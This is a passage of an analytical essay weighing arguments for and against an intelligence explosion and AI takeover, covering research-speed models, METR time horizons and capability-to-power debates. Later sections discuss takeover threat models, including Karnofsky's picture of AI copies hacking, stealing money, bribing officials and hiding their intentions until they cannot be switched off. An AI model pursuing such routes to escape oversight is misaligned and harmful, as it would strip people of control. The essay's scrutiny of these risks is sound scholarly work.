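Thorstad's first reason is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. The second is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easier ones first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies spent enormously more on that research.

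This is strong evidence that a fixed number of researchers would make slower progress over time. Thorstad argues that the same applies to AI systems doing research, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. But if software could do the research, the number of researchers wouldn't be fixed, since each improvement in efficiency would let a company run more copies of it on the same computers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

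The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program can run faster and the last tenth can't, the whole program can run at most ten times as fast. The fourth is physical. Chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains at best.

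But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad can reasonably ask defenders which scale they mean, but progress that is linear on one scale isn't necessarily slow.

Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting fast progress and finds most of them plausible but modest. He accepts, for example, that an AI would improve by reading the Library of Congress, but notes that humanity already has it and hasn't become superintelligent. He concedes that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". This matters because the case for AI risk doesn't obviously require machines as far beyond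 us as we are beyond mice. Systems somewhat better than the best people, running in millions of copies, might be enough, and his five reasons are much weaker objections to such systems.

### How long each round takes

Economists often model self-improvement with an equation of this kind:

rate of improvement = c × A^r

Here A is the system's capability, c is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is below 1, it grows more slowly. If r is even slightly above 1, the model predicts that capability will become infinite by a definite date.

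Ord shows that this prediction depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, developers design a system, train it and use it to help design the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, a term he borrows from population growth and nuclear chain reactions. In a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a week, developers can complete at most about 52 in a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

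Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink that far. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades to develop, while a better way of training models takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that organizes its work, but he expects the gains from such rewrites alone to run out quickly. He finds it plausible that progress would start at the present exponential rate, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

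An intelligence explosion could level off well below any ultimate limit on intelligence, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits. Ord criticizes writers who tacitly assume that an explosion would end in something close to perfect rationality. But he also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics. Even without an explosion, if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

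### The work that AI can't yet do

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base their argument on how quickly the number of AI systems doing research could grow. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and the systems' efficiency about tenfold, so the number of systems at a given level of capability could grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. If AI research effort ever matched human effort and kept growing 25-fold a year, it would be roughly 25 times the human effort a year later.

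More researchers won't help much if they all lack the same ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model lets any number of weak researchers replace a strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. He proves that even with unlimited computing:

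maximum research capacity = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − s))

- L is the amount of human research labour.
- a is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- s is the substitutability of tasks, a number between 0 and 1. It measures how far plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At 0, it doesn't help at all, and research goes only as fast as its slowest task.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and s is 0.5. Then 1 − a is 0.1 and the exponent 1/(1 − s) is 2, so the maximum is L/0.1², or 100 times what the people could do alone. A factor of ten comes from moving everyone to the remaining tenth of the tasks, which then get ten times as much human work as before. The other factor of ten comes from the unlimited supply of AI work on the other tasks, which partly makes up for what people still can't get done. If s is 0, this second gain disappears and the maximum is ten times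 what the people could do alone, as in Thorstad's example of a program whose last tenth can't be sped up.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if s = 0 | Maximum if s = 0.5 | Maximum if s = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 L | 4 L | 5.9 L |
| 90 percent | 10 L | 100 L | about 370 L |
| 99 percent | 100 L | 10,000 L | about 134,000 L |

These are upper limits that assume unlimited computing. With 90 percent of the tasks automated and s at 0.5, computers doing the work of 81 times the human staff would raise research capacity to 50 L, half the maximum. A hundredfold increase in capacity also wouldn't make progress a hundred times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find.

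Tadepalli concludes that an explosion needs two kinds of progress at once, even if the number of computers and people stays the same. AI must become able to do more of the tasks, or the people doing the rest will slow everything down. It must also become more efficient, or the same computers will be spread over more and more tasks. He estimates a return for each kind of progress, and each return must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. A return above 1 on efficiency means that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency.

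His best estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability (with a range of 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain, and efficiency only just passes the threshold. When he drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, 49 percent produced an explosion. He warns that this isn't the probability of one, since the data are too poor to support a precise figure. The simulation is more useful for showing what we need to find out, such as how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

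The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also leaves out the possibility of AI with much better judgement than any person about which research to pursue, which could make an explosion more likely. But it is a proper answer to the complaint that the appeal to self-improvement is a trick, because it makes explicit what would have to be true for an explosion to happen, and some of the quantities involved can be measured.

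### Measuring how long a task AI can do

Defenders can also drop self-improvement and extend existing trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each computation three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computation by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply it by 10 billion. Genewein and colleagues don't know how much more capable this would make AI systems. If each equal gain in capability takes exponentially more computation, even this growth would bring only steady progress.

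To find out, someone has to measure capability itself. The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it uses estimates.
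3. It gives each AI system six attempts at every task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the system's 50 percent time horizon.

A horizon of two hours means that the system has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and the system usually finishes several times faster.

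| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5, based on the smaller set of tasks, was 2 hours 17 minutes.

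Even so, a rise from a few minutes to many hours in three years is far larger than any of these corrections. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The estimated growth is faster when the starting date is later. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days counting from 2023, and every 89 days counting from 2024.

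These differences become enormous when someone extrapolates. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every T days, then after t days it will be:

horizon = 16 hours × 2^(t/T)

Two forecasts extend the same measurements by two years. With a doubling time of 196 days, the result is about 212 hours, or a little over five working weeks. With a doubling time of 89 days, it is about 4,700 hours, or more than two working years.

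By the spring of 2026, the best systems had become too capable for the test. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. It published new results in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note the same difficulty, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical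 arguments.

### What a rising trend can support

A single test can become too easy as models improve, so the research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never played each other. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, lists a score of 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

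The index and the time horizons use different methods, and both show rapid, sustained progress. That is a good reason to expect the abilities they measure to keep improving, at least for the next year or two. Anyone who says that no one has given a reason to expect more capable systems has to explain why these trends would stop immediately.

A trend can't support a forecast about abilities that nobody has measured. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. Its tasks are well defined and need little background knowledge, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic marking. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers, who know less about a project than experienced staff do. Systems also do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Even within the test, a horizon doesn't cleanly separate the tasks a system can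 do from those it can't. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

This weakens Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. But if much of that work is choosing what to study, the measured horizon could double again while people still did most of the work.

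Ord makes the same point with the extreme case of an infinite time horizon. This would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It might still learn slowly, lack creativity or be unable to do harder tasks of other kinds. The same result would be 100 percent if it were reported as a percentage of correct answers, which sounds less like superintelligence than an infinite score does.

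A score is even weaker evidence that a system has power, because none of the tasks requires beating an opponent or getting an official's permission. If the trend continues, it supports the claim that "the horizon will reach a year", but not the claim that "the system could take over a country".

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If self-improvement is under way, AI companies should be making faster progress than they used to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI already accelerates its work. It also says that a system able to design its own successor without people doesn't exist yet and "is not inevitable".

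In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research is done by AI. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company rated the work with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. At that point, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress.

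That isn't surprising, because a large jump in the share of work that AI leads can produce a fairly modest gain when people still do most of the work. If we treat the 26 percent as fully automated, which exaggerates Claude's role, Tadepalli's formula with s at 0.5 gives at most 1/0.74², or about 1.8, times the research that people could do alone, even with unlimited computing.

Newer figures point to a greater acceleration. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the index of test results that Anthropic uses, the figure was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster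 growth in computing wasn't the cause. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Researchers mainly used AI as an assistant. Tadepalli's formula doesn't cover this use because it treats each task as done either by AI or by people.

Including unreleased models affected the result. In its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the internal models rule out the argument that there was one jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace, which someone looking only at public models could still make. He also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

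But the evidence has serious weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast, because speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. Even "twice as fast" depends on the scale used, for the reason Ord gives about chess ratings.

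The writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence very differently. In September 2026, he argued that OpenAI's figures for real research tasks had hardly moved, and in November he followed up with newer data from inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. Naam thinks that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that real work is much messier.

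Naam and METR could both be right. Scores on tasks with clear answers could be rising twice as fast as before while AI gets better at messy work only slowly. METR's results on judgement are consistent with this. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so the two companies may be at different stages.

Even if METR's figure is correct, it doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. After doubling, the speed of progress could keep rising or level off. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle which will happen without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, since growth that looks too weak now could strengthen later, and growth that looks strong enough could weaken. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several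 times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

Better data would help more than further argument. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking what happens inside companies instead of relying on test scores, for example by measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to staff. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in a 2026 report for the Elasticity Institute, propose directly measuring how strongly research responds to improvements in AI. Tadepalli would start with efficiency, because existing estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of about ten. CSET observes that, for now, almost all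 such information comes from what the companies choose to release.

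## Whether greater capability brings power over the world

A system that could finish a year-long software project without a mistake might still be unable to make anyone obey it. The case for AI risk therefore also depends on the premise that greater capability brings power over the world. Katja Grace questioned this premise at length in her 2022 list of gaps in the standard case.

### A genius in the Stone Age

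Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate us. Grace thinks this argument gets the source of human power wrong. In the AI Impacts list, she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Intelligence probably produced much of Bob's power, but hardly any of that intelligence was his own. He benefits from discoveries that earlier generations passed on, and from banks and the internet, which help him deal with strangers.

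On this view, a machine with the intelligence of one person and nothing else would be about as powerful as Alice. In practice, AI systems can read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with one another. But Bob's power also depends on whether he has a job, money and legal rights, and people may decide not to give AI systems any of these. If a system's owners keep everything it earns, it doesn't get richer by working.

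Grace applies the same reasoning to inventions. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. She says that anyone who expects a machine slightly cleverer than a person to build better weapons than a whole society can is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She allows an exception for work that depends on a few outstanding people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9 on some scale, the first machine to solve one at level 10 surpasses all of humanity at mathematics, even though it is only a little better than they are.

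She also doubts that intelligence outweighs advantages such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

A reader replied that Grace had switched between general intelligence and specific skills. Elected politicians may have only slightly higher IQs than their voters, but they are probably far better at politics. This is a good answer to the IQ figures, but it makes the case for AI risk harder to defend, because high scores in mathematics are weak evidence of political skill.

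Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, answered the whole list in a single tweet, which a colleague copied into the comments. He replied to the doubts about power that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and they will build almost any protein that the genetic instructions describe. Soares presumably meant that every living cell already contains the machinery for making extraordinary things, and that we can't make them mainly because we don't know what instructions to write, so anyone who could work out the instructions by thinking would gain a great deal of power.

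The ribosome shows that some powers depend largely on knowledge. It doesn't show that anyone could work out the right instructions for it without making proteins and seeing what they do. Someone would also have to synthesize the DNA, and that person might ask what it was for.

Soares also responded to Grace's comparison with corporations. Grace had rewritten the standard argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, do things that no individual could do and seek power, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Soares answered that a company can't become superintelligent by adding people. This has some merit, because adding people often fails to produce better thinking. In 1999 Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, even though strong players were advising them. But the corporations Grace had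 in mind get their power from money, staff and contracts rather than brilliant decisions, and a superintelligent machine would start without those resources.

### Cats and emus

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar case in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asks how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would have got his cat into a carrier. Hawking could have known everything about the behaviour of cats and still failed if the cat didn't want to go. Einstein could use his arms, but he would have had to rely on force rather than intelligence, and the cat might still have resisted him. Cegłowski also recalls the Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in 1932 and gave up after the birds scattered.

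These examples are good evidence against the view that the cleverer side wins every encounter, but they are less convincing about what happens over time. Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat, and most owners do eventually get their cats to the vet. Similarly, the authorities went on paying bounties to people who shot emus, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The cleverer side did much better with this method than with the one that had failed because it had money and willing helpers, and because the emus couldn't stop it from trying again.

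### Long plans in a noisy world

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will become extremely capable, but doubt that it would gain much from being a better long-range strategist. They argue that the real world is so noisy that nobody can see far ahead, so more intelligence soon brings little improvement in long-range planning. It helps much more with short tasks that have clear results, such as writing a program, and people can use AI systems as tools for such tasks without giving them long-term goals. A system that plotted to take over would therefore face people with excellent AI tools, and its only advantage would be in long-range strategy, where greater intelligence helps least.

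The argument has force, but as with the pinball, corrections along the way partly replace foresight. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with a 10 percent chance of failing for reasons no one could foresee. Even a perfect planner will complete the whole plan only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But if the planner notices each failure and can retry that step once, the chance that a step fails falls to 1 percent, and the plan succeeds about 82 percent of the time, even though the planner can't see any further ahead.

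Much therefore depends on whether a failed step can be repeated. A burglar who sets off the alarm may not get a second chance, but someone whose fraudulent emails fail can send more. Barak and Edelman also assume that people's AI tools would be about as good as the hostile system at everything except strategy, and that people would be using them in time. These assumptions are plausible if many companies have similar systems, but much less so if one system is months ahead or if the tools are copies of the hostile system.

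Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar argument about the limits of data. He grants that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, programming and proving theorems. But most important decisions concern societies, markets or the weather, and he argues that extra reasoning about these has diminishing returns once reliable information runs out. A system with good crime statistics, for example, can find rough patterns in where crime is likely, but it can't predict who will commit which crime and when. Heylighen thinks self-improvement has the same limit. A machine may become more efficient by rewriting its own software, but it learns nothing about the outside world by doing so.

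Diminishing returns in accuracy don't always mean diminishing returns in a contest, though. Grace makes this distinction when she asks how much room there is to do better than people. She suggests that forks are already about 95 percent as good as they could be, so no designer could make one twice as good. But winning a competition only requires being better than the opponent, so a small advantage can decide the result. If two investors can both forecast prices only slightly better than chance, the one with the slightly better forecasts can still take the other's money. Seizing power is a competition, so Heylighen's limit would apply to both sides without making them equal.

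He also argues that no agent could remove every obstacle to its goal. It would have to think of hurricanes, termites, software bugs and much else, and its solutions would interfere with one another. If it replaced wood with metal to stop termites, for example, it would then have to deal with rust. That is true, but governments hold power without listing every threat to it, just as chess engines beat us without examining every possible game.

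The argument about data is better, but like Kelly's, it is weaker against a system that can pay people or run a laboratory. Heylighen also accepts that AI could be dangerous. He warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because those that spread most successfully might compete with people for electricity.

### Capability, power and permission

The difference between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence and superintelligence slippery concepts and propose to separate them into capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they think people owe their power mainly to their tools, not their biology.

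The blog post *Existential and/or Normal Technology* singles out a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that contrasts two views of how people might lose control. In the view they reject, a more capable system is more or less automatically more powerful, so safety depends on controlling the system itself. In their own view, capability turns into power only if people let it, so safety also depends on institutions, incentives and rules. A bank, for example, could use a very capable system to look for fraud without letting it move any money.

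Narayanan and Kapoor also expect new capabilities to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan describes the stages from an invention to its wide use. In his example, language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. A few individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and other people and organizations adapt much later. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so the systems can't remove them by improving their own design.

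*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make all calculations about what AI can't do "moot". By itself, this reply is open to the charge of circularity. A system capable enough to overcome every barrier will by definition overcome them, but Narayanan and Kapoor had asked how better software would get past barriers that aren't software. To answer them, a defender has to pick a barrier, such as the need for an official's signature, and explain how the system would forge the signature, buy it or do without it.

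Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had not meant a biological limit. They argued that people forecast better with better polls, training and computers, and that the remaining errors come mostly from events no one could foresee.

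Unlike most claims in this dispute, these two predictions can be tested, and researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are. The results depend on whether the people being compared with an AI system may use AI themselves. If they may, every improvement in AI helps both sides, and it will be hard for an AI system to gain a large advantage. That is the right comparison as long as people control their AI tools and can keep up with them. Someone who needs an hour to read the advice of his own AI system can do little to defend against one that acts in seconds.

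Narayanan and Kapoor can also be accused of arguing in a circle. They remark that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological", and that opposing worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them. Defining power as only what institutions grant would make an AI system without permission powerless by definition, yet burglars have power over other people's property without anyone's permission. Hospitals and airlines adopt new technology slowly because they are careful, but a system trying to take control wouldn't have to wait for them to adopt it. It would have to get past their security, and judging how good that security is requires security engineers.

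### What thinking faster can't speed up

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast would do the thinking in 0.8 weeks but still wait 20 weeks for results. It would finish in 20.8 weeks, which is only about 4.8 times as fast.

In general, if a share p of a project is thinking and a machine does that part k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

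speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 5 in this example.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

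The rest of the work can be anything that thinking doesn't speed up, such as growing cells, pouring concrete or getting a licence. The formula supports the critics when a project involves a lot of such work, but much less when the project is almost entirely thinking, as breaking into a computer network may be.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examines the bottleneck of experiments more closely. The paper separates three things that people often lump together as intelligence. Intelligence itself (I) is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test, compared between systems that know the same facts. Knowledge (K) consists of the tested facts a system can look up. Control (C) is the range of actions it is able and allowed to take. Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and adds up three routes to having an effect on the world:

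competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

The first term stands for using new discoveries, the second for following known recipes, and the third for acting without understanding, as an incompetent dictator can. A system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but only a tenth of the possible control scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.3. One with no intelligence, half the knowledge and complete control scores 0 + 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. Luuk says the formula is an accounting device, not a measured law. It can't serve as evidence that control matters more than intelligence, because it assumes that from the start.

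Luuk's evidence about knowledge is more substantial. Archimedes was as brilliant as almost anyone after him, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation and the experimental results that led to it. A superintelligence would know everything people know today but would have to discover the rest. Luuk accepts that reasoning sometimes comes before experiment, but points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and could not confirm it until 2012.

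He then simulates an agent that has to find useful hypotheses in a pool that also contains useless ones. With probability β (beta), which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the pool is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

If one hypothesis in twenty is useful, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 0.145 chance of choosing a useful one, and a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.905 chance, so the superintelligent agent progresses about 6.2 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. In the simulations, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

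The last result is the most important. Tests take time, and choosing them well doesn't make any of them shorter. The limit of 9 means much less, because it follows from setting the ordinary agent's intelligence at 0.1. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one set at 0.0009, the limit rose to 1,000 and the simulated advantage reached 82. No one knows which value describes human scientists, so we can't use the model to estimate how far a machine might outpace them.

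A defender can also object that p isn't fixed, because better thinking reduces the number of experiments that a project needs. In Luuk's model this is where all the advantage of intelligence comes from. If the machine in the first example needed only a quarter of the experiments, it would wait 5 weeks instead of 20 and finish in 5.8, which is about 17 times as fast as before. With m for the factor by which experiments shrink, the formula becomes:

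speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

Computation can replace experiments, sometimes on a huge scale, as it has in biology. Working out the shape of a protein in a laboratory could take months or years, but since 2020 the program AlphaFold has predicted many shapes accurately from the genetic sequence alone. It could do this only after learning from more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had found over several decades. Some waiting also can't be avoided, such as the five years it takes to test whether a drug is still safe after five years.

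Luuk himself lists important exceptions. Experiments on software run at the speed of computers. The knowledge needed for a catastrophe may already exist, or someone may already have built the dangerous equipment and secured it poorly. He recommends that critical actions require independent approval, preferably with a physical step. In the digital version of his simulation, ten such delays cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because both had to wait for the approvals. His argument is also directed at takeovers that last from minutes to a couple of weeks. It does not rule out a takeover that needs several years of experiments, or one that needs none.

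### Millions of ordinary minds

Most of these objections concern one exceptionally intelligent system. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, avoided them in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* by assuming AI systems no more capable than people. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He pictured the copies earning money, hacking, doing research and recruiting human allies until they had equipment that people couldn't easily switch off.

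The number comes from dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so the computation used in training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The result depends heavily on those two guesses. If training took 10²⁷ calculations and each copy needed 10¹⁵ a second, there would be only about 32,000 copies.

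Karnofsky's argument supplies something Grace had found missing. She wrote that whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total. They probably couldn't if it came to slightly more than one von Neumann, and they probably could if it matched a million human civilizations. A large population of copies could also build up and share discoveries as people do, which answers her point about culture. Another of her readers concluded that her objections mostly suggest a later takeover, not an impossible one.

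The step from capability to power is still incomplete. A hundred million copies could think about a hundred million things at once, but they would wait as long as anyone else for an experiment to finish. If they were all copies of one model, they would also share its blind spots, and a trick that worked on one might work on all. At the start, they would also be running on computers that belong to people. Karnofsky's argument requires them to hide their intentions or find protectors for long enough to change that. He makes this stage less mysterious by requiring only things that people have done, such as stealing money and bribing officials.

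### Small armies and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, examined three cases from the early sixteenth century in which a small group conquered a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque used a handful of ships to seize ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can take over a large part of the world within a few years if it has somewhat better technology and more experience of such conflicts.

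Disease considerably weakens Kokotajlo's first two cases. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital in 1520, including the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca ruler whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answers this objection with his third case, because disease gave the Portuguese no such advantage in the Indian Ocean. But Afonso conquered ports, not the empires behind them.

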